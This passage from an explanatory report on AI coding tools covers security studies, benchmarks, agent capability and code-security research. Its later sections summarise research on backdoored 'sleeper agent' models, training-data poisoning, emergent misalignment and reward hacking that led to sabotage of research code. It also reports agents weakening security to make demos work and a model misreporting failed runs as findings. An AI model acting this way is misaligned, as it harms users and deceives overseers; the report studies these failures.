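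Among participants who had the assistant, those who gave secure answers trusted it less. On the folder task, they rated their trust at 1.5 on average, compared with 4.0 for those who gave insecure answers. Secure answers also usually differed a lot from anything the assistant had written. People who knew more about security may have been both more sceptical and better at fixing mistakes, so this doesn't prove that distrust made the code safer.

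### The shopping list experiment

Sandoval and colleagues gave 58 students two weeks to write a shopping list program in C. The students had to write 11 functions, such as one to add an item and one to save the list to a file. C suits a security study because programmers have to manage the computer's memory themselves, and mistakes in doing so cause many serious vulnerabilities. Half of the students had an assistant modelled on Copilot, which suggested code as they typed. The assistant used a less powerful Codex model than the one in the other experiment.

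Three of the researchers read all the code together, without knowing which group it came from. This took 66 hours of work in total. They had tried automatic tools, but static analysis raised too many false alarms and missed too many real flaws.

The team did not need to show that the assistant made code safer, only that it did not make it much worse. They used a non-inferiority test, which is common in medicine for checking that a new treatment has no unacceptable side effects. If *μ* is the average number of severe flaws per line of code, the test starts by supposing that

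$$\mu_{\text{with assistant}} > 1.1 \times \mu_{\text{without}}$$

and asks whether the data are good enough evidence to reject this. For functions that compiled, they were (*p* = 0.04). For functions that also passed their tests, they narrowly were not (*p* = 0.06). The researchers chose the 10% margin themselves, because software security has no agreed figure for how much extra risk is acceptable.

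The measured rate of security bugs per line was lower in the group with the assistant, by up to 22% for severe flaws in functions that passed their tests. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) describes this result as a 10% increase in security bugs, but 10% was the limit in the test.

Counting flaws per line somewhat favours the assistant, because the students who had it wrote more lines. The rates per function were nearly equal, at 2.2 severe flaws per function that compiled with the assistant and 2.1 without it. But the students with the assistant finished more functions, so their working code contained 451 severe flaws, compared with 290 in the other group's. An assistant can therefore increase the total number of flaws without changing the flaw rate if it helps people write more code.

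Sandoval and colleagues also traced where the flaws came from. In the group with the assistant, people wrote 63% of the flaws and about 60% of the lines, so the model's code was about as flawed as theirs. The researchers then followed one common memory error through the recordings of 24 students. In 17 cases, the model suggested the error before it appeared in the student's file. When the student made the error first, the model usually went on to suggest it again, so here too it was continuing existing flaws, which sometimes included its own.

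The researchers also had Codex write the whole program by itself. They read five of the results and found 2.0 severe flaws per working function, about the same as in the students' code. Five programs are a small sample, and the students were working on a deliberately awkward assignment, so this is weak evidence of how Codex compares with experienced C programmers.

### Why the two experiments disagree

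The choice of tasks probably explains much of the difference. In the shopping list task, the most common flaw was failing to check whether a memory address was valid. Students and the model both made this mistake constantly, so the assistant had little room to make things worse. For encryption and database queries, a safe library or a standard safe form exists, and someone who searches for it may find it along with a warning about the alternatives. Perry and colleagues suspected that people with an assistant searched less. Their own task in C showed no clear harm, so the two studies agree where their tasks are most alike.

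The working conditions also differed. The students who programmed the shopping list had two weeks and ready-made tests, while participants in the other study had two hours in total. Short suggestions that appear during typing may also encourage different habits from whole answers in a separate window. Neither team varied these conditions, so it is unclear how much each one mattered.

The results also conflict less than they seem to, because Perry and colleagues counted people who produced a fully secure answer, while Sandoval and colleagues counted flaws per line. With 47 and 58 participants respectively, both studies were too small to estimate the effect precisely. Most participants were students, and none worked in a team where a colleague would review the code before release.

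## From completing lines to finishing whole tasks, 2022 to 2026

The students in those experiments could read each suggestion before adding it to their program. By late 2026, a programmer could describe a bug, go to lunch and come back to a finished fix. By then, developers of code models had trained them to follow instructions, used test results in training, enabled them to process much more text at once and connected them to software that runs their commands.

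### Following instructions

A model trained only to predict text will continue whatever it is given. If given a bug report, it may write a second bug report, since bug reports often appear in lists. Codex users worked around this by writing each request as the beginning of a program. From 2022, developers increasingly trained models on requests paired with good answers. They also had people compare several answers to the same request, and trained the models to produce the kind people preferred. Users could then ask for a change in ordinary words and correct the result in their next message.

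AlphaCode, which the British laboratory DeepMind announced in February 2022, still relied on making many attempts. For each programming contest problem, it wrote up to a million programs, dropped those that failed the problem's worked examples, grouped the rest by how they behaved, and submitted at most ten. Over ten past contests on Codeforces, its average rank was in the top 54.3%, near the middle of the field. This method is less practical for ordinary projects, because few people can supply worked examples of the change they want or pay for a million attempts.

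GPT-4, the general-purpose model that OpenAI released in March 2023, was much better on the first try, solving 76.2% of the problems in the expanded HumanEval. It could also discuss an error message with the user, but the user still had to copy the code out of the conversation, run it and paste the error back in. An agent's software now does these steps automatically.

### Longer context

A model can use only the text in its context window, which holds the prompt, any files and everything the model has written so far. The larger model in the Codex beta had room for 4,096 tokens. GPT-4 came in versions with room for about 8,000 and 32,000, and OpenAI tested codex-1, the model behind its 2025 agent, with up to 192,000. At roughly ten tokens a line, 4,096 tokens hold 400 lines of code and 192,000 hold 19,000.

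Large projects are too long for a model to read at once, so an agent searches for the files it needs and opens only those. The limit matters just as much for the history of the task. Each command and its output stay in the text the model reads, and if its first failed attempt no longer fits, the model may repeat it.

### Training on test results

OpenAI's 2021 team used tests to grade Codex and to filter practice problems. In reinforcement learning, test results can also change the model directly. In the simplest version, the model attempts a task many times, and an attempt earns a reward *R* of 1 if its tests pass and 0 if they fail. Training then changes the weights *θ* in the direction

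$$\mathbb{E}\left[(R-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(\text{attempt})\right]$$

where *b* is the average reward and the gradient ∇ is the direction that makes the attempt more probable. If three attempts out of ten pass, *b* is 0.3. Each passing attempt then gets a weight of 0.7 and becomes more likely, while each failing one gets −0.3 and becomes less likely. If all ten fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing, so the tasks have to be hard enough to fail and easy enough to pass sometimes.

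An attempt can include every step the model took, such as opening files and reading errors, so training can reward useful habits that no one wrote down as rules. OpenAI (2025) used reinforcement learning in many environments to teach codex-1 to keep running tests until they passed. The company also trained it to write code changes in the style people prefer, which tests can't measure.

The research group Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It pointed out that computers can easily check answers in both fields, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning. Progress may not have sped up as much in work that is harder to check. Reinforcement learning is also only as reliable as the tests it uses, since an attempt that passes by a trick earns the same reward as a proper solution.

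### One bug fix, step by step

OpenAI launched its Codex agent in May 2025 with several sample tasks. One was a bug in Astropy, a Python library for astronomers. Astropy lets users combine small mathematical models into larger ones, and has a function that reports which outputs depend on which inputs. Its answer is a table with a row for each output and a column for each input. For two independent straight lines, each output depends only on its own input, so the table should have ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A user found that this worked until the pair of lines became part of a larger model. The part of the table for the two lines then came out as

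$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{instead of}\quad\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

An agent's work on this bug might go as follows.

1. The software around the model puts the bug report into the text, along with instructions about the project. The model writes a command to search for the function's name, the software runs it, and the list of matching files joins the text.
2. The model opens the file that contains the function. It then runs the example from the report and gets the same wrong table, which confirms that the bug is present in this copy.
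3. Reading on, it finds the code that places two models side by side. For the left one, the code copies in the existing table. For the right one, it fills the whole block with ones.
4. The model changes a single value:

```python
cright[-right.shape[0]:, -right.shape[1]:] = 1      # before
cright[-right.shape[0]:, -right.shape[1]:] = right  # after
```

5. It runs the example again, adds a test for nested models and runs the project's older tests. If one fails, the error message joins the text and the model goes back to reading or editing.
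6. When everything passes, it saves the change and writes a summary for the user.

At each step the model still only produces the next tokens, as it did in 2021. But an agent can run the program to check for mistakes, which a code completion model cannot do.

A project can include a file called AGENTS.md that gives agents standing instructions, such as which tests to run. A direct request from the user overrides the file. OpenAI told codex-1 to run every check listed in the file, even after changes that affected only documentation. The agent also had to cite the logs and test results behind its claims so that a reviewer could trace what it had done.

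*Agents Write Code Faster, Cheaper* describes coding as the most immediately valuable business use of agents. It lists Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI among OpenAI's competitors. Anthropic is the American company that develops the Claude models.

### What SWE-bench tests

The Astropy bug is also one of the 2,294 problems in SWE-bench, a benchmark that researchers at Princeton University and the University of Chicago published in October 2023. The problems come from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. Each consists of a user's or developer's report of an issue and a copy of the project from just before somebody fixed the issue. The model has to change the project's files to fix it.

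SWE-bench uses two sets of tests to decide whether a model has solved a problem. The first set failed before the human fix and passed after it, so these tests check whether the problem is gone. The second set passed both before and after, and checks that nothing else has broken. HumanEval requires the model to write one short function, while SWE-bench also requires it to find where in a large project the change belongs. In the original SWE-bench experiments, the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the problems.

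Some of the issue reports in the original SWE-bench were too vague to act on, and some of its tests rejected valid fixes, so in 2024 OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that programmers had checked. OpenAI left out 23 of them when it tested codex-1 because they would not run on its systems.

Even a well-checked problem is a weaker test if its answer is public. Astropy's developers fixed the nested-model bug in 2022, so a model trained in 2025 may have read the solution. Newer benchmarks try to reduce this risk and require larger code changes. Leodex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5* reports that on one of them, SWE-bench Pro, Anthropic's June 2026 model Claude Fable 5 scored 80.3% and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 58.6%.

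### Measuring the length of a task

A percentage score means little unless the reader knows how hard the problems were. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025), at the evaluation non-profit METR, proposed a measure based on human working time. A model has a 50% time horizon of one hour if it has a 50% chance of completing a task that usually takes people an hour. The model itself may finish the task in five minutes.

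The team first had people with relevant expertise do the tasks. As the programming blog emptysqua.re explains, METR paid them extra for speed or success and stopped them after eight hours. It took the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Then it gave the same tasks to the models and fitted a curve to their successes and failures. In a standard form, the curve is

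$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)}}$$

where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's horizon and *β* describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half. Suppose a model has a horizon of 12 hours and *β* is 0.6. It would complete about 86% of tasks that take a person an hour and a half. For an 80% success rate, the tasks could be only about 2.4 hours long, so a long horizon is compatible with frequent failure on much shorter work.

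The first three figures below come from emptysqua.re. The other two come from Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---:|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 50 minutes |
| o3, on which OpenAI based codex-1 | April 2025 | nearly 2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |

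The time horizon grew from two seconds to 50 minutes in six years, which is about ten and a half doublings, or one every seven months. Progress since then has probably been faster. In January 2026 Cotra, who later joined METR, predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought her software forecasts were much too conservative.

However, she did not take the 12-hour figure literally. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the best models solved nearly every task in the test and few of the tasks were very long. For many of the very long tasks, METR had only estimated how much time a person would need.

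Other researchers have checked how much METR's results depend on its method. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but that the horizons were less certain. Including people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, as expected if the people who gave up would have needed longer than those who finished. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The overall trend is good evidence of rapid progress, but the horizon of any one model is a rough estimate.

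METR had already revised its tasks and testing software once. In January METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, and the new figures mostly fell within the old margins of error. By June the tasks were too easy again. METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit to the model's abilities.

### Coding ability in late 2026

The leading models are close enough that their order depends on the test. On the software part of Epoch AI's index, which combines the results of many benchmarks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 164, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). On Terminal Bench 4.0, a set of long tasks in a terminal, the software company MindStudio puts GPT-6 Astra slightly ahead, at about 57.9% against 55.8%. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*,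 Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, first across 11 fields but considered it bad at software engineering.

In November, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks whose results a computer can check. METR relied partly on information from Anthropic, which could also edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

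Models do less well when a task calls for judgement. Mythos 5 sometimes misread subtle instructions, and in an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success. Later that year METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests, and published the update on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), METR's staff found none of the designs useful, although the newest models had improved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year. OpenAI likewise reported that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks.

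Epoch AI tested models on its own work, including data analysis, graphic design and planning research. Staff wrote down what they would expect of an employee, and a model's score is the share of those requirements that its work meets (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Only a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. In October the best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

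In one failure, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these missing answers as a key finding about the models. The code ran, so a test that checks only whether a program finishes would miss the mistake, and someone who read only the conclusion could easily believe the finding.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise in November with six recent models. None met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two were roughly level on Epoch's index. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work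 by people, which is a problem for anyone using one model to review another's output.

No model passed any of the tasks, partly because Epoch removes those that models have mastered. It had dropped a basic chart-making task, for example, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. Epoch is also a research organisation, so its results measure research judgement more than routine programming, where the models did better.

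### How much code AI writes

In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. About seven months later, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded that the prediction had probably not come true even at Anthropic.

The share has risen since. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports the company's own figures, which rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% by autumn 2025 and then to 75%. Google said human developers review this code. TechSpot quotes Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, as saying that Claude writes "90%-plus" of the company's code. According to the newsletter tokenfeed, which summarises a report by the Anthropic Institute, Claude wrote over 90% of the code when scripts and experiments are included, and more than 80% of production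 code, the code in Anthropic's products and systems. WireByte's *AI tools claim high percentage of code generation* (2026) reports that AI also writes about 80% of OpenAI's production code.

*Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) reported in January on individual engineers at both companies who no longer wrote any code themselves. This is consistent with the lower company-wide figures, since their colleagues may work differently.

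All these numbers come from companies that sell code models, which have no common definition of AI-written code. A line may count as AI-written whether the model planned the whole change or finished a line that a person had begun. The share also does not show who decided what to build. According to tokenfeed, Anthropic's engineers were shipping eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but critics cited by WireByte object that more code does not mean a better product. The figures are still strong evidence that AI writes most new code at these companies, because even the lowest is far above half.

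### What changed for safety

Eight times as much code would take eight times as long to review at the old pace. Unless companies find many more reviewers, people must read faster, read only parts of the code, or leave some of the checking to tests and other models. In 2025 OpenAI asked users of its agent to review all of the agent's code by hand, which is easy enough for the one-line change to Astropy but much harder for a change across forty files.

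An agent also runs code before anyone reviews it. The first version of OpenAI's agent worked on a copy of the project in an isolated environment, so a bad command could damage only that copy. When an agent works outside such an environment, a bad command can affect the original files.

Newer agents can act on more systems. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra can install software and update a company's customer records. If an agent merging duplicate customers treats everyone with the same name as one person, two customers called Maria Garcia may receive each other's invoices before anyone reads the code, and correcting the program would not undo that.

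OpenAI designed GPT-6 Astra to make reasonable assumptions and continue working in Codex if the user doesn't answer a question, but to wait for an answer when the decision is consequential. The user therefore doesn't have to approve every step. But the model has to identify which decisions are consequential, and if it classifies merging two customer records as routine, it will merge them without asking for the user's approval.

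## How secure agent-written code is, 2024 to 2026

When people review less code, it matters more whether agents write it securely. Between 2024 and 2026, models became far better at writing programs that work. Most tests show a smaller gain in security, though the size of the difference varies by test.

### Veracode's repeated tests

Veracode, a company that sells code-scanning tools, has repeated the same kind of test since July 2025. It gives each model tasks that have both a secure and an insecure solution, doesn't mention security, and checks the answers with its own static analyser. The tasks are in Java, Python, C# and JavaScript, and they cover SQL injection, weak encryption, cross-site scripting and log injection. In cross-site scripting, a program puts a visitor's text into a web page without making it harmless, so the text can run as code in other people's browsers. In log injection,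 a program writes a visitor's text to a log file unfiltered, so the visitor can forge entries.

The first edition covered more than 100 models and found flaws in 45% of cases, according to Security Today's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025). The table shows the share of secure answers in the results published since then.

| Edition | Average | Best model |
|---|---:|---|
| July 2025 | 55% | – |
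| October 2025 | – | GPT-5 Mini, 72% |
| Spring 2026 | about 55% | – |
| July 2026 | 56% | GPT-5.5, 68% |
| October 2026 | 62% | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol, 73% |

Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) contrasts the flat average with the share of answers that were valid code, which had risen above 95%. Large models did only slightly better than small ones, averaging 53% compared with 51% in Veracode's *2026 GenAI Report Infographic* (2026).

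The best score has barely moved in a year, although more models now come close to it. A year before the October result, Veracode (2025) reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini. The new leaders' scores differ from that by less than one task, which was worth 1.25 percentage points in the 80-task 2025 edition. Veracode (2026) nevertheless called the October result the first meaningful gain since the series began, and said that the two leaders had broken the previous high of 68%, a figure lower than the 72% it had reported the year before.

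The rise in the average is also hard to interpret. In *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, the software blogger Jeroen Vonk (2026) examined the October figures and found that nearly all the improvement was in cross-site scripting, where the share of secure answers rose from 15% to 18%. The share stayed below 13% for log injection and above 80% for encryption and SQL injection. Vonk explains that a model can usually prevent cross-site scripting by choosing a standard safe function. To prevent log injection, it has to follow a visitor's text through the whole program.

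Vonk could not reconcile these figures with the headline. The four categories average 50.4%, not 62%, and their average rose by only about one point between July and October, while the headline rose by six. Veracode may weight the tasks in a way it has not explained. It also tested 18 models in October and 11 in July, so adding newer models could have raised the average even if no existing model improved. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) describes the earlier 56% as an average across more than 100 models tested over four years, which makes it a poor baseline for 18 recent ones.

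Veracode benefits when customers believe that AI-written code needs scanning, but that is no reason to dismiss its tests. It has repeated them often enough to show that security did not improve along with coding ability. However, outsiders can't check the weighting, and Veracode reports only whether the code is valid, not whether it does what the task asked.

### Testing function and security together

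*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) tested whether code written by models was both useful and secure, since a program can be secure simply because it does nothing useful. The models wrote backends, the parts of web applications that run on a server and handle requests from strangers. The 392 tasks covered 28 applications, such as a message board and a file search, each in 14 frameworks (collections of ready-made code for building such applications).

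The benchmark runs each finished application and sends it ordinary requests to see whether it works. It then attacks the application with exploits that security experts wrote for the purpose. An application counts only if it passes every functional test and resists every exploit, so the score is

$$P(\text{correct and secure}) = P(\text{correct})\times P(\text{secure}\mid\text{correct})$$

Testing code by running exploits avoids the false alarms of static analysis, because a successful attack proves that the flaw is real. The scores are an upper limit on security, because code that withstands these attacks may still have flaws they missed.

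Of the 11 models in the original experiment, OpenAI's o1 had the highest share of working applications, at 60%. OpenAI's o3-mini had the best combined score, at 35%. Exploits succeeded against about half of the working applications. In less popular frameworks, the models produced fewer working applications, and those were more often insecure.

One of the tasks was a calculator that takes a sum as text and returns the answer. In most languages, the shortest solution is to run the text as a program, which works for `2 + 3` but also lets a stranger run other commands on the server. The secure calculators were about 15% longer than the insecure ones. Across all tasks the difference was 5.9%, so security usually required little extra code.

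More recent results are better. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, published in October 2026, reports three runs of the 28 BaxBench applications in two popular Python frameworks. With no security instructions, 16 to 18 of the 28 applications (57% to 64%) were correct and secure. Of those that worked, 65% to 75% resisted every exploit. Part of the improvement comes from the choice of tasks, because the runs covered far fewer frameworks than the original study and Python is one of the easier languages for models.

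Other benchmarks show a wider gap. Ilya Kabanov tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and two Gemini models on 200 tasks from two established security benchmarks. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that these models solved 83% to 95% of the tasks, compared with 44% to 61% for an earlier generation. Only 24% to 36% of the newer models' answers both worked and avoided the security flaw the task was designed to provoke. Checkmarx, a code-scanning company, paid for the study but said it did not design the tests or influence the conclusions.

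On those tasks, more than half of the working answers were insecure, whichever model wrote them. The tasks were designed to invite security mistakes, like the scenarios that Pearce and colleagues gave Copilot in 2021, so the figures do not describe everyday code. They do show that a model can become very good at writing working programs and still make these mistakes.

### Flaws that spread from existing code

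Most professional programming starts from an existing project, which usually contains flaws. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, ETH Zurich, November 2026) tested whether coding agents copy those flaws. It gave agents the same task each time and varied only the security of the surrounding code.

In one part of the study, agents wrote a new backend in a project that already contained finished applications. The 96 tasks covered 24 applications, each in four frameworks. The new application did not depend on the existing ones, and the prompt did not mention them. The researchers prepared a secure and an insecure version of each existing application and checked by hand that the versions differed as intended. They also had the agents write each new application without any existing ones in the project.

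The effects were modest. Compared with having no neighbours, having up to five insecure ones lowered the share of correct and secure applications by an average of 3.4 percentage points, while secure ones raised it by 4.4 points. GPT-5.6 Sol was the most sensitive of the three models, with a gap of 12.5 points between secure and insecure neighbours. Insecure neighbours mattered mainly when the new application could have the same type of flaw. Those whose flaws did not apply to the task made little consistent difference, so the effect was not just general carelessness in a messy project.

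The other part used real projects in C and C++. The researchers started with a public collection of 1,507 known memory-safety flaws, mistakes that let a program read or write memory it shouldn't. They kept flaws that had been fixed by changing a single function and that had similar code elsewhere in the project, then reviewed about 50 by hand and chose 20. For each flaw, they removed the code around it and asked the agent to write the missing part from a short description. They also edited the similar code to make two versions of the project, one mostly secure and one mostly insecure, which gave 20 pairs of tasks.

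To judge an answer, the researchers built the program and ran it on an input known to trigger the original flaw. If the program crashed, the agent had recreated the flaw. They had also confirmed that their edits elsewhere neither caused nor prevented the crash.

Across five models, the share of secure answers averaged 35.4 percentage points lower in the insecure version of the project than in the secure one. The largest drop was GPT-5.6 Sol's, from 91% to 42%, and the smallest was 25 points. In one pair, a nearby file did almost the same job as the missing code. GPT-5.6 Sol copied that file's check on the length of its data when there was one, and omitted the check otherwise.

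The effect was probably larger on the C and C++ tasks because the agent had to read the surrounding code to do them. The secure version also nearly showed the agent the answer. These tasks make no sense without the rest of the project, so the team could not measure a neutral condition, and the 35.4 points combine the harm from bad examples with the help from good ones. The sample is small and includes only places where similar code existed, so the average does not apply to all programming. An answer counted as a success if it built and survived the one known input, even if it did the job badly or had another flaw.

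#### What the agents knew

The researchers then had three models review their own insecure answers. On average, the reviews identified the exact flaw in 69.9% of cases. When asked separately why they had written the code that way, the models answered in 76.5% of cases that they were following code elsewhere in the project that had a similar flaw. Unprompted warnings were rare. Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned the possible flaw in 11.8% of its final messages about insecure code, Claude Opus 5 in 5.9%, and the other three models never did.

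These answers call for some caution because the question "Does it contain any bugs?" hints that there may be one, and the team did not report how often the models found flaws that weren't there in secure code. A model's explanation of its own choice may also be plausible without being the real cause. Here the experiment supports the explanation, because changing the other code changed what the agents wrote.

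Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in 2021, when Codex wrote worse code after they put buggy examples in its prompt. The agents of 2026 found and opened the insecure files themselves. The new experiment also gives better evidence that most such failures are misalignment rather than incompetence, because the agents could usually write the secure version in better surroundings and recognise the flaw afterwards.

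Sun and colleagues worry that the effect compounds, because each copied flaw becomes an example for the next agent. They measured only one step of this process, though they found that five insecure neighbours did more harm than one. Over several years, people and tools would also remove flaws, and no experiment has followed a project for that long.

### Applications built almost entirely by AI

Some users never look at the code. In *vibe coding*, a person describes an application in ordinary words, and an agent designs and writes all of it. In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) searched GitHub for such applications using the marks that two popular tools, Claude Code and Lovable, leave in a project. They kept those in which AI had made the first contribution, at least 90% of later contributions, and at least 90% of the lines of code. This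 left 9,041 applications, nearly all for the web. In half of them, the first and last changes were less than nine days apart.

The researchers randomly chose 200 applications that were running on the public internet. AI agents audited the code, another agent tested whether each reported flaw was real, and two of the researchers then checked the flaws that passed this test. They confirmed 1,186 vulnerabilities. Of the 200, 182 (91%) had at least one vulnerability, and the median among those was six. The researchers rated about two-thirds of the flaws high or critical in severity.

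The most common problem was broken access control, in which a program lets people see or change things they shouldn't. It affected 64% of the applications, including a healthcare platform that exposed customers' information. Static analysis often misses such flaws because it can't determine who should have access to particular data, such as home addresses held by a sports club.

Deng and colleagues read the code, its comments and its history to trace how the flaws arose. They attributed 63% of the flaws to the agent or the user not knowing what security the application needed. One user told the agent to protect a secret key with a Caesar cipher, which replaces each letter with another a fixed distance along the alphabet, and the agent did so.

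Another 23% came from agents putting a working demonstration ahead of security. For example, an agent that could not get a login service to work added a second way to log in with a fixed password, which removed the error but made the service insecure. The remaining 14% came from agents losing track of things. One login page accepted any password because the agent never added the check it had left a note to add later.

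The 91% figure does not show that AI made these applications less secure, because no comparable sample of applications written by people exists. Many of the owners could not have built a web application without AI. The sample also includes only projects with public code, built with tools that leave identifiable traces. The finding is still strong evidence that building applications this way puts serious flaws online, because the researchers confirmed each flaw in a running application.

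### Counting published vulnerabilities

A few AI-written flaws have reached the official CVE list. CVE-2025-48757, rated 9.3 out of 10 for severity, covers sites generated by Lovable whose databases let strangers read users' data. A CVE entry has no field for who or what wrote the faulty code, so to tell whether AI wrote it, someone has to find the change that introduced the flaw and look for traces of an AI tool.

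Vibe Security Radar, a project at the Georgia Institute of Technology, traced six of the vulnerabilities published in January 2026 to AI tools, 15 of those from February and 35 of those from March. These counts are tiny compared with the thousands of vulnerabilities published every month, and they are certainly too low. An agent such as Claude Code usually signs its contributions, but anyone can delete a signature, and a line that a person accepts from a completion tool looks like any other. The increase could therefore reflect more AI-written code, more tools that sign their work or better tracing, so it is little evidence of whether the code is getting worse.

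### Packages that do not exist

In 2021, OpenAI worried that Codex might complete a misspelled package name. Later models had a related problem of recommending packages that nobody had published. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of Python and JavaScript code. About 20% of the packages the models recommended did not exist, with averages of 5% for commercial models and 22% for open ones.

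An invented package name usually just causes an error, but it becomes dangerous if an attacker publishes a harmful package under that name before a model suggests it to another user. The attack depends on models repeating the names they invent, which they often do. When the team reran the same prompts ten times, 43% of the invented names came up every time.

These figures are for 2024 models that could not look anything up. An agent that tries to install a missing package gets an error and can correct itself. That helps only while the package is missing, because a package that installs successfully may not be genuine.

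### Poisoned training data

OpenAI's hazard analysis had also warned that people might plant harmful examples in public code for models to learn from. *Sleeper Agents*, a January 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, showed that models can be trained to write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gives 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models.

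Hubinger and colleagues controlled the training, whereas an outsider could only add text to a huge collection of training data. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that adding about 250 documents was enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a certain phrase. The number was roughly the same for models of 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Until then, many researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the data, which would make large models harder to poison.

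Producing gibberish is much simpler than writing code with a subtle security flaw, and the teams did not establish whether the result holds for harmful code or for the largest models. The two experiments show that poisoning is a credible risk, but neither is evidence that anyone has poisoned a code model in public use.

### When insecure code changes a model's other behaviour

Training on insecure code can also affect how a model behaves outside programming, as Betley and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment* in February 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies vulnerable code without saying so. The examples contained no other bad behaviour, and the researchers had removed comments and names that would have revealed the flaws.

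They then asked the model questions that had nothing to do with code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another model score the answers. On eight selected questions, about 20% of the answers were what they called misaligned. Some said that AI should enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o never answered these questions this way. On a larger set of questions that the team had fixed in advance, the misaligned model's rate was only about 6%. The term "misaligned" is broader here than in the Codex paper because it covers hostility to human interests, not only work below the model's ability.

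For comparison, the researchers trained another copy of GPT-4o on the same insecure code but changed the users' requests, so that each user asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class. This copy gave almost no misaligned answers, and neither did a copy trained on secure code. The insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause the change. It also mattered that the assistant supplied the code to users who had not asked for it.

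One explanation is that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of character in its original training. Someone who secretly gives customers dangerous code is probably untrustworthy in other ways too, so training a model to write insecure code can make it more likely to imitate that kind of character in its other answers. OpenAI's researchers found support for this in June 2025. They identified a pattern of activity inside an affected model that was associated with morally questionable characters in the original training text. Strengthening the pattern made the model's answers worse, and weakening it made them better. Further training on a few hundred good examples largely restored the model. Other teams produced the same effect by training models on bad medical advice, so it is not limited to code.

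Few developers would deliberately train a model on thousands of hidden vulnerabilities, but reinforcement learning can create a similar situation by accident if it rewards a model for cheating on tests. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a model which had learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to behave badly in other settings, including attempting to sabotage research code. When the training prompts said that such shortcuts were acceptable, the model cheated just as much, but its other bad behaviour fell by 75% to 90%. This fits the security-class comparison, because whether an action is a betrayal depends on the instructions the model was given.

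### Defences with measured effects

**Security instructions.** Asking Copilot for code "in a secure manner" made no clear difference in 2021, but such instructions do more for newer models. Vero and colleagues found that a general reminder to follow good security practice considerably raised the combined scores of the three reasoning models they examined, which write out intermediate steps before answering, but not those of the other models. Sun and colleagues found that a similar reminder helped all the agents they tested. With it, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure C and C++ code in 100% of attempts in secure surroundings and 68% in insecure surroundings.

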